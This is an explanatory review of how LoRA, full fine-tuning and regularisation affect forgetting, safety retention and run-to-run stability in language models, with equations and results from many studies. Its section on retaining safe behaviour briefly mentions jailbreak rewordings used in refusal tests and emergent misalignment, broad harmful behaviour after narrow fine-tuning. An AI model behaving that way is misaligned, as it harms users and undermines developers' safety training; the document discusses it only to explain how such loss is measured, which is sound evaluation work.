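# How the choice of fine-tuning update affects stability in language models: LoRA, full fine-tuning and regularisation

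## What is updated in fine-tuning, and what stability means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and it adapts the model to a particular job, such as answering medical questions or following instructions in a chat. The developer chooses which of the model's weights may change, how far each training step moves them, and whether to penalise change. These choices affect how much of the original model remains. Most controlled comparisons have used open models of up to about 14 billion parameters (trainable numbers). The leading commercial models are far larger, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation.

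InstructGPT is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' prompts, and then fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. (Reinforcement learning on human rankings of the outputs came afterwards.) The SFT step minimises a quantity called the loss. For a single example, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

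$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y^*$ is the example answer, which is $|y^*|$ tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The token at position $t$ is $y^*_t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is $-\log 0.1$, about 2.3. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

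Training computes the gradient of this loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of that step.

The loss depends only on the example answers. If a step that improves the model's chemistry also damages its French, the damage does not raise the chemistry loss, so minimising that loss does not require undoing it. Fine-tuning can therefore cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities or behaviour that it had before. Retention is how much of these the model keeps.

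The behaviour at risk includes what developers call aligned behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that follows its users' instructions and is helpful, honest and harmless. They noted that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large. Experiments on fine-tuning require a narrower, testable definition. In this sense, an aligned model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests, and does not start to misbehave outside the task it was trained on.

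### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight of the model may change. Most of the weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes these matrices and trains a small set of parameters instead. The most popular PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

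$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, while $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but not $W$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the whole correction.

At the start of training, $A$ holds random numbers and every entry of $B$ is zero. The product $BA$ is therefore zero, so $W'$ equals $W$ and the model with LoRA attached gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The first step changes only $B$, because the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor. The gradient for $B$ likewise contains $A$, so if both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. Full fine-tuning also starts from the original weights, but the two methods differ in which weights they can reach from there.

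*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix from a model with 7 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 of its weights. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains $B$ and $A$ (the paper swaps the two letters), which have 65,536 entries each. That makes 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.78% of the original number. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so it is 12.5% of the original number at rank 256 and equal to it at rank 2048.

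Training only 0.78% of the parameters can still change every entry of $W$, and generally does, because the product $BA$ is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. Rank 16 means that the correction can respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input. The rank does not limit how large the correction is along those directions, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and $\alpha$. Much of the disagreement over LoRA and forgetting is about whether the rank of the change or its size protects the model's older abilities.

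"LoRA" also covers a range of set-ups, so two papers can report on it at the same rank and still have trained rather different things. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which each layer uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another. Biderman and colleagues adapted all the main matrices and set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, so the factor $\alpha/r$ was always 2. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines for its research blog, *Connectionism*, keeps $\alpha$ at 32, so the factor is 2 at rank 16 and one eighth at rank 256.

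### Memory, and where these methods came from

People took up LoRA largely because it reduces the memory needed for training. Running a model requires memory for its weights. Training also requires memory for the gradient of every trained parameter, and the usual optimiser, Adam, stores a running average of each parameter's past gradients and another of their squares. Adam uses the average of the squares to adjust the size of that parameter's steps. The weights that LoRA freezes need none of this extra memory.

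Biderman and colleagues calculate that full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 GB of memory, because each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, four each for the weight, its gradient and Adam's two averages. In their LoRA example, 70 million parameters are trained, 1% of the total, and the frozen weights are stored at two bytes each. The frozen weights then take 14 GB and training takes 1.12 GB, for a total of 15.12 GB. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduced the memory needed for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Biderman and colleagues' calculation leaves out activations, the intermediate results held in memory while a batch of examples is processed. When they measured peak memory on real hardware, LoRA saved about 40% with small batches and only about 15% with large ones.

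Researchers were freezing models and training small added parts before LoRA. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) were the first to use this approach for transfer learning in language processing, in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, building on earlier adapter modules by Rebuffi and colleagues. They inserted small layers, called adapters, into BERT. Each adapter compresses its input to a much shorter list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the list again and adds the result to the input. Like LoRA, an adapter starts out changing almost nothing, and Houlsby and colleagues observed that training could fail if the adapters changed too much at the start. Their adapters averaged 80.0 on the GLUE collection of language tests, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6%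 as many trained parameters per task.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) left the model's layers unchanged and trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, which the model processes as if they were "virtual tokens". They trained only 0.1% of the parameters. The method matched full fine-tuning at turning tables into text and did somewhat worse at summarising news articles.

Hu and colleagues objected to both designs. Adapters are extra layers, and the hardware has to work through them in sequence; on a version of GPT-2 given one short input at a time, they added 20 to 30% to the running time. Prefixes use up part of the limited input length and are awkward to optimise. LoRA avoids both troubles, because after training one can add $BA$ into $W$ once and run the result at the original speed. (Later variants such as DoRA, PiSSA and orthogonal fine-tuning change how the update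 is built or where it starts.)

Freezing the original weights $W$ makes earlier behaviour recoverable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its older abilities while the adapter is in use. This early work can mislead on that point. Houlsby and colleagues write that a model with adapters has "perfect memory of previous tasks", which is true in their setting because the shared weights never change, so swapping adapters restores the earlier behaviour exactly. Similarly, subtracting $BA$ in LoRA restores $W$. Someone who deploys a fine-tuned chatbot, though, runs it with the adapter in place for every request, including those unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so how well it keeps its older abilities has to be tested.

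### Three meanings of stability

Papers on fine-tuning use "stable" for at least three properties: a model keeps its abilities, it keeps its safe behaviour, and a training recipe gives similar results each time. A recipe can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if a model loses its French in every run, the recipe is repeatable but doesn't preserve the model's abilities.

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "stability" to mean the retention of existing abilities, and contrasts it with "plasticity", the capacity to learn the new task. It measures stability by comparing a model's average accuracy on tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and general reasoning before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics raised its maths score from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered its average on these general tests from 47.0% to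 34.2%.

The choice of benchmarks affects how much of the loss a study detects. Biderman and colleagues average three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Joshi and colleagues use nine categories, some of them multiple-choice and others requiring the model to write code, solve a problem or carry out an instruction. They found most of the loss in the tests that require free writing, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively steady. If that pattern is general, multiple-choice questions alone will miss part of the damage under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

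Another way to measure stability is to compare the model's next-token loss on general text, such as web pages or books, before and after fine-tuning. If the loss rises, the model has become worse at predicting ordinary writing. This measurement takes little compute and picks up changes too small to alter a benchmark answer, but it doesn't show which ability has suffered. A related measure, KL divergence, directly compares the output probabilities of the original and tuned models.

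**Retention of safe behaviour.** A model that learns a new ability in later fine-tuning may lose its alignment. Ouyang and colleagues had the reverse problem. During the reinforcement learning stage, their model got worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, which they call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text. Mixing in data that represents earlier learning is called replay.

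The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that the model declines to answer. Testers send it harmful requests, sometimes reworded as "jailbreaks" to get around its training, and count the refusals. A fair test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. The refusal rate doesn't capture emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. To detect it, testers have to ask the model questions unrelated to that data.

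An average score can also hide a loss of safety. Joshi and colleagues count refusal of harmful prompts and robustness to jailbreaks as two of their nine categories. If refusal alone fell by 18 points, the average of the nine would fall by only 2, which is within one of the limits on forgetting that they use to select models. They do report some results by category, and those are the relevant ones for a study of safety.

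**Similar results across seeds and settings.** A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists these choices for BERT as the starting values of new weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A text-generating model needs no new output layer, so full fine-tuning leaves only data order and dropout to chance. LoRA also has random starting values, because its matrix $A$ is initialised randomly.

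To measure this kind of stability, researchers repeat a run with different seeds and report the standard deviation of the final scores, as *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) does with 25 seeds. The spread varies widely between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds and found a variance in accuracy of 12.83 on COPA, a causal reasoning test, and 0.07 on QQP, a test of detecting duplicate questions. These correspond to standard deviations of about 3.6 points and less than 0.3 points. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the effect of the seed was strongest on small datasets, where the best of many runs scored well above the expected score of a single run. Because training was unstable, Houlsby and colleagues ran their adapters with five seeds on GLUE and kept the best model, which hides the spread.

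Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, point out that the standard deviation is a narrow measure even when researchers report it. Two runs can both score 80% and disagree on as many as 40% of the questions, if they get different ones wrong. Many recent comparisons also use only three seeds, which makes the standard deviation itself rather uncertain. Sensitivity to settings should be measured the same way, by varying the learning rate or batch size instead of the seed. Li and Liang, for instance, found that training their prefix vectors directly was so sensitive to the learning rate and starting values that they had to pass the vectors through an extra network.

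### Four views

Biderman and colleagues hold that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but usually also learns less. Thinking Machines holds that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of the size developers typically use after pretraining, provided they tune both methods properly. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from badly chosen settings, above all a learning rate that is too high. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA, on the view that developers do better to discourage harmful change explicitly through regularisation. Regularisation is any term or rule in training that discourages a chosen kind of change.

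## The case that low-rank updates forget less

The argument for LoRA as a safeguard against forgetting is that its update can respond to only a few input directions. In a layer with 4096 inputs, a rank-16 update leaves the output unchanged along at least 4080 independent directions. If a model's French relies mostly on directions that training on chemistry doesn't affect, the model should keep most of its French. Full fine-tuning offers no such guarantee, because it can change the layer's response to every direction. On this view, low rank is itself a regulariser, because it restricts the update without adding a penalty to the loss.

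The guarantee is incomplete because real inputs seldom lie entirely along the unaffected directions, and because low rank doesn't limit the size of the update. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study the effect of size in a toy transformer that repeats one attention head at every layer and treats tokens as interacting particles. They use the distance between the tokens' final positions with and without a LoRA update as a proxy for forgetting. For random low-rank updates, the tokens stay close to their original paths only while the update is small, and even a small update can push them away after enough layers. The toy model leaves out training, so finding out how large an update LoRA produces in practice requires experiments.

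### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues started most of the later debate. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on programming and on mathematics, using question-and-answer datasets (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for maths) and, in separate runs, up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. The raw-text runs are continued pretraining rather than SFT, but forgetting is a concern there too. After trying a range of learning rates for each method, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. On the question-and-answer data, they trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs (passes through the dataset).

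The measure of learning was the share of problems solved on HumanEval (164 short Python tasks) or GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems). The measure of retention was the average accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

After 16 epochs on the code questions, the retention score was 0.414 for full fine-tuning, 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64 and 0.609 for LoRA at rank 16. In mathematics the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256. A plausible reason is that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is, so neither method has to change the model as much. LoRA also forgot a lot when trained on code, with its score at rank 64 falling from 0.652 after one epoch to 0.509 after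 16. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* acknowledges that LoRA tends to forget less, but adds a penalty to address the drops that remain.

Sixteen epochs is longer than a developer would normally want to train, though. Full fine-tuning scored highest on HumanEval after 8 epochs and on GSM8K after 4. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, and that the interesting question is how much each method forgets for a given amount learned. The table pairs runs with fairly close task scores from their results.

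| Training data | Method and duration | Task score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | Full, 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Code questions | LoRA rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Raw code | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Raw code | LoRA rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Maths questions | Full, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Maths questions | LoRA rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
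| Maths web pages | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Maths web pages | LoRA rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |

The first pair is the best evidence for the low-rank view in these experiments. At the same HumanEval score, LoRA retained 18.5 points more. The match in learning is less exact than it looks, because 164 problems leave a sampling error of several points, and full fine-tuning scored higher than rank 256 at 4 epochs when the models sampled their answers with more randomness. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier doesn't close the retention gap, since its retention score had already fallen to 0.595 after one epoch on the code questions, below LoRA's after four. It is unclear whether a lower learning rate would have closed the gap, because the sweep compared each method's rates by task score, not retention.

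On raw code, LoRA's advantage shrank to 1.8 points, and LoRA needed five times as much data to reach it. LoRA had no advantage in mathematics. Full fine-tuning learned slightly more from the maths questions for the same retention, and on the web pages it scored higher on both learning and retention. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for maths.

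Their result on Tülu-v2-mix, a more typical dataset of roughly 326,000 conversation, maths, science and code examples, also depends on when training stops. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had a retention score of 0.660, against 0.649 to 0.653 for the three LoRA models. By six epochs it had fallen to 0.621, while LoRA ranged from 0.629 at rank 256 to 0.657 at rank 16. Full fine-tuning learned the mixture in two epochs and then got worse, whereas LoRA needed about four epochs to learn it. A developer who stopped each method at its best point would have seen little forgetting from either.

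Biderman and colleagues also tested the idea that LoRA acts as a regulariser. On the code questions, they compared it with two standard regularisers applied to full fine-tuning: weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers. Neither reduced forgetting noticeably, whereas LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. This is a fairly weak test, because both techniques are designed to prevent overfitting, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values.

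*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* provides more direct evidence by generating 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counting how many were distinct. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, and LoRA fell in between. So LoRA kept the model closer to its original behaviour than full fine-tuning did on the new task too, although counting exact matches is a crude way to measure variety.

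### Intruder dimensions

LoRA at low rank usually learned less in these runs, so its better retention could simply reflect weaker training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods when they fit the task about equally well. It trained RoBERTa-base, a small, older model used for classifying text, on six classification tasks, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and the LoRA models 86.8% to 87.4%. The match was looser elsewhere, as on WinoGrande, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.1%. Measured by loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

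This supports the low-rank view, though the experiment used a small model and only one learning rate for full fine-tuning. The same paper reports less forgetting under LoRA for Llama-2-7B, but it used models that Biderman and colleagues had trained and released, so this result doesn't independently confirm theirs.

To see what the two methods had done to the weights, Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

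$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies this by a strength, $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. The strengths are called singular values and the directions singular vectors. The $u_i$ are all at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. Sorting the parts by strength puts the layer's most influential directions first.

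Biderman and colleagues had already applied this decomposition to the weight changes from full fine-tuning. In one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix of a model trained on raw code, it took more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the change. Even at their earliest checkpoint, the changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. Full fine-tuning therefore uses many directions that LoRA cannot, and the low-rank argument depends on this. They ran the analysis only for continued pretraining, and they note that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

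Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed the whole matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest directions still closely matched an original one. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions matched none of them, and the paper names these *intruder dimensions*. A singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

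where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. The cosine is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In practice they took the ten strongest singular vectors of each tuned matrix, compared each with every original one, and added up the intruders over the whole model.

In many dimensions, a vector can be nearly orthogonal to every axis in a complete set. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4096 axes has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, with each of them.

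The LoRA models contained intruders (at ranks up to 256 for Llama-2-7B), while the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. LoRA trained on maths at rank 2048 had none. Intruders probably appear because LoRA has to put its entire update into a few directions, so each can become strong. Adding even one random direction stronger than anything already in the matrix will normally create an intruder.

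*VeFA* (2025) objects to this way of detecting them because cosine similarity between weight matrices is sensitive to symmetries of the network, such as reordering its neurons, that leave its behaviour unchanged. This would be a serious problem for two networks trained separately, but it seems less serious here because the tuned model starts from the original's weights and fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder its neurons.

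Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI at rank 8 with several learning rates and tracked the models over five epochs. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with loss on pretraining text, a measure of forgetting. For the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either set of models.

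They then changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they multiplied the strongest intruder by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 leaves the model as it is and 0 removes the intruder:

$$W_\lambda = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

For Llama-2-7B trained on maths at rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting (measured as the rise in pretraining loss) and lowered task accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16 on maths, the same setting removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15.0%. For the code model at rank 64, it removed only 12.7% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 5.0%. In the RoBERTa models, weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which direction is weakened.

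The experiment is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. They can't explain why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, which produced almost none and still forgot more on each single task. Full fine-tuning must forget for some other reason, perhaps because it makes many small changes across the existing directions. Low rank seems to limit how many directions training can disturb, but also to make the update more likely to disturb a few of them strongly.

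Which effect is larger depends on the settings. In the RoBERTa learning-rate sweep, the runs had similar accuracy after five epochs, but higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the largest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues, who report this result, write that less forgetting under LoRA "is not a guarantee". The scaling constant $\alpha$ also matters. Fixing it at 8, as Hu and colleagues did for RoBERTa, gave similar task accuracy to setting it at twice the rank, but produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting at high ranks.

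Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to predict when intruders appear. Suppose one multiplies a trained LoRA update by a strength $s$, so that $s = 1$ is the model as trained. They derive a critical strength for each layer,

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where $\gamma$ is LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha/r$, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the update, and $\bar\theta$ is a threshold computed from the singular values of the original matrix. Across 18 adapters on seven models, the prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of layers. That figure alone isn't impressive, since assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold does equally well, but the formula needs no such measurements and also predicts fairly well which layers will have intruders.

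With rank 256 and the maths data, 91% of the adapted layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, while none in OLMo-2-7B did. Doubling the strength of the Mistral update raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 9,092. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.) Scaling a rank-16 update to OLMo-2 to four times its trained strength raised perplexity only from 6.0 to 7.5. When Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal overall size, those in layers past the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. If these results hold up, a developer can't judge LoRA's safety by rank alone, because it also depends on how strong the update is in its main direction and on the model being fine-tuned.

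### Learning several tasks in a row

If each round of fine-tuning adds its own intruder dimensions, LoRA should forget more over repeated rounds. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. For LoRA, they merged the update into the weights after each task and started a new one for the next. The two methods reached equal accuracy on the first task. LoRA then lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

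In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) reports that LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning but ended with lower average accuracy. He trained BERT-base on four language tasks in a row, in five runs with different seeds, using LoRA at rank 8 on two of the attention matrices. He measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on a task between the end of training on it and the end of training on all four, averaged over the first three tasks. The drop was 19.9 percentage points for full fine-tuning and 0.6 for LoRA. Final average accuracy over the tasks was 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA.

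Adding the accuracy each method lost back to its final average gives its average accuracy just after learning each task, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. The loss is three quarters of the average forgetting, because the model had no chance to forget the last of the four tasks. All four tasks have two possible answers, so guessing at random would score 50%, and always giving the more common answer would do somewhat better. A model that learned nothing would show zero forgetting on this measure, and LoRA had apparently learned very little, so it had very little to forget.

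The lower accuracy therefore undermines the comparison as evidence that LoRA protects what a model has learned. The learning rate may well be the cause. It was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate used for full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues used $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA at rank 8, over seven times Pandey's rate, and this difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two sequential studies. Pandey's measure also covers only the tasks taught during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what happened to the abilities BERT had from pretraining. A developer might reasonably give up five points on the new tasks to keep those abilities.

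Pandey attributes most of the reduction in forgetting to keeping nearly all the original weights fixed, rather than to the low rank itself. In a further experiment, he froze different parts of BERT and trained the rest directly. Training only the last two layers gave 14.8% forgetting. Freezing all twelve layers, which leaves little more than the final classifier to train, gave 3.1%, close to the 2.6% for LoRA on every layer in the same set of runs. However, a nearly frozen model also has little capacity to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether it forgot less because its weights were protected or because it was only weakly trained.

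He also tried elastic weight consolidation, a form of regularisation that lets all the weights change but penalises changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. It forgot 15.5% and finished with an average accuracy of 67.0%, higher than either LoRA or plain full fine-tuning. The comparison is only rough because the runs used different seeds.

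## The case that LoRA and full fine-tuning are equivalent when both are tuned

Pandey trained LoRA at the learning rate he used for full fine-tuning, and adapted only two of the attention matrices. According to Thinking Machines, both choices hold LoRA back. With suitable settings and a dataset of typical size, *LoRA Without Regret* argues, LoRA reaches the same loss as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, so the choice between the two is mainly a matter of cost. (The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its fine-tuning service, Tinker, offers LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* explains.)

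The argument starts by comparing how much information a dataset contains with how much a LoRA update can store. Thinking Machines cites an estimate, from earlier experiments on synthetic data, that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit for each token. Rank-256 LoRA on all the main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B trains 0.70 billion parameters, enough to store about 1.4 billion bits, or 1.4 billion tokens. The 73 million tokens of code questions that Biderman and colleagues used would fill about 5% of that. Their 20 billion tokens of raw code would need about 14 times the available capacity, and Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA falls behind on datasets of that kind.

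The estimate is loose. A model can generalise from its examples without memorising them, so a smaller adapter may be enough. But the 2-bit figure describes what a network can absorb in very long training, so a developer would need to run an experiment to find out how quickly an adapter learns.

### Loss at ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu3, a collection of instruction-following examples, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. It swept the learning rate separately for every condition, so that neither method used a rate chosen for the other, and kept the rate constant within each run.

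For each rank, the team plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by each step. Loss fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, and the lines for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA were very close. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then left it, the smallest ranks earliest. They kept learning after that point, only more slowly. With a model of 1 billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be random variation. (In the same study's reinforcement learning experiments, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.)

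The supervised experiments measured only log loss on the new data, so they do not show that the two methods forget equally or leave a model equally safe. Shuttleworth and colleagues' MNLI models, for example, had similar accuracy under both methods but forgot different amounts. The Thinking Machines result challenges the claim that LoRA learns less, but leaves open whether it forgets less. If LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning and forgets less, it would be the better choice for retention while also needing fewer computing resources.

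How high the rank has to be is less certain. Thinking Machines Lab gives Tinker's users a very rough rule that LoRA should train at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the example answers. Tinker's default rank of 32 trains about 88 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, so by this rule it suits datasets with up to about 88 million answer tokens. Biderman and colleagues' results suggest that the rule can set the number of parameters too low. On their code and maths questions, ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, and only rank 256 matched it. Yet rank 64 trains about 175 million parameters on a model of this size, well above the number of tokens in either dataset. Either those datasets needed more capacity than the rule predicts, or the rank-64 runs had some other problem, such as a poorly chosen learning rate.

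### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

On Tulu3, LoRA did best at about ten times the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. To find out whether this ratio depends on the model, Thinking Machines ran sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{LR} \propto M\left(\frac{2000}{h}\right)^{p+q}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The exponent $p$ depends on the model family. For full fine-tuning, $M$ is fixed at 1 and $q$ at 0. For LoRA, fitting both gave 9.8 for $M$ and 0 for $q$, so the ratio stays near ten at every model size.

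The ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning may be higher in short runs. Because LoRA's $B$ matrix starts at zero, changes to $A$ barely affect the model at first and affect it more as $B$ grows, even at a constant learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence.

A developer who switches to LoRA and keeps the old learning rate would therefore train at about a tenth of the best rate. Comparisons among LoRA's variants have a similar weakness, since *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the variants reach about the same peak performance once each has a suitable learning rate.

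LoRA's best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The reason is the $1/r$ in LoRA's scaling factor. Write $b_i$ for the $i$-th column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ for the $i$-th row of $A$. The correction to the weights is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

which is $\alpha$ times an average of $r$ products. Every $a_i$ starts with random numbers from the same distribution and every $b_i$ starts at zero, so the first training step changes each product by the same expected amount. Averaging 256 such products gives a less noisy result than averaging 16, but the expected value is the same. A learning rate that suits one rank should therefore suit another, at least early in training. In practice the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried that a bug had made the program ignore the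 rank.

This argument covers only the first step. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extend it to later steps and to other scaling factors. They analyse a single LoRA layer in a very wide network, and replace Adam with a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. Let $\gamma$ be the factor that multiplies $BA$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $n$ the width of the layer. One training step then changes the layer's output by an amount of order

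$$\max\left(\eta\gamma r,\; \eta^2\gamma r n\right)$$

In a wide network, the second term is larger at useful learning rates. Keeping it constant requires $\eta$ to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma r n}$. If $\gamma = \alpha/r$, the rank cancels out. If $\gamma$ is the same at every rank, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. Biderman and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 2, so by this theory the best learning rate at rank 256 would be a quarter of the best at rank 16. Chen and colleagues' sweeps broadly agreed with both predictions on several models, including Llama-3.2-1B trained on Tulu3.

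They also found that the tenfold ratio depends on how LoRA is initialized. When they reversed the usual initialization, making $B$ random and $A$ zero, and set $\gamma$ to 1, most models had nearly the same best learning rate under LoRA as under full fine-tuning. For the usual initialization, their theory implies that the ratio should grow with the square root of the model's width, whereas the Thinking Machines fit gives a constant ratio. Thinking Machines could not satisfactorily explain the constant ratio either. It tried to derive the ratio and got $h/(2\alpha)$, which would be 64 for a hidden size of 4096 and an $\alpha$ of 32.

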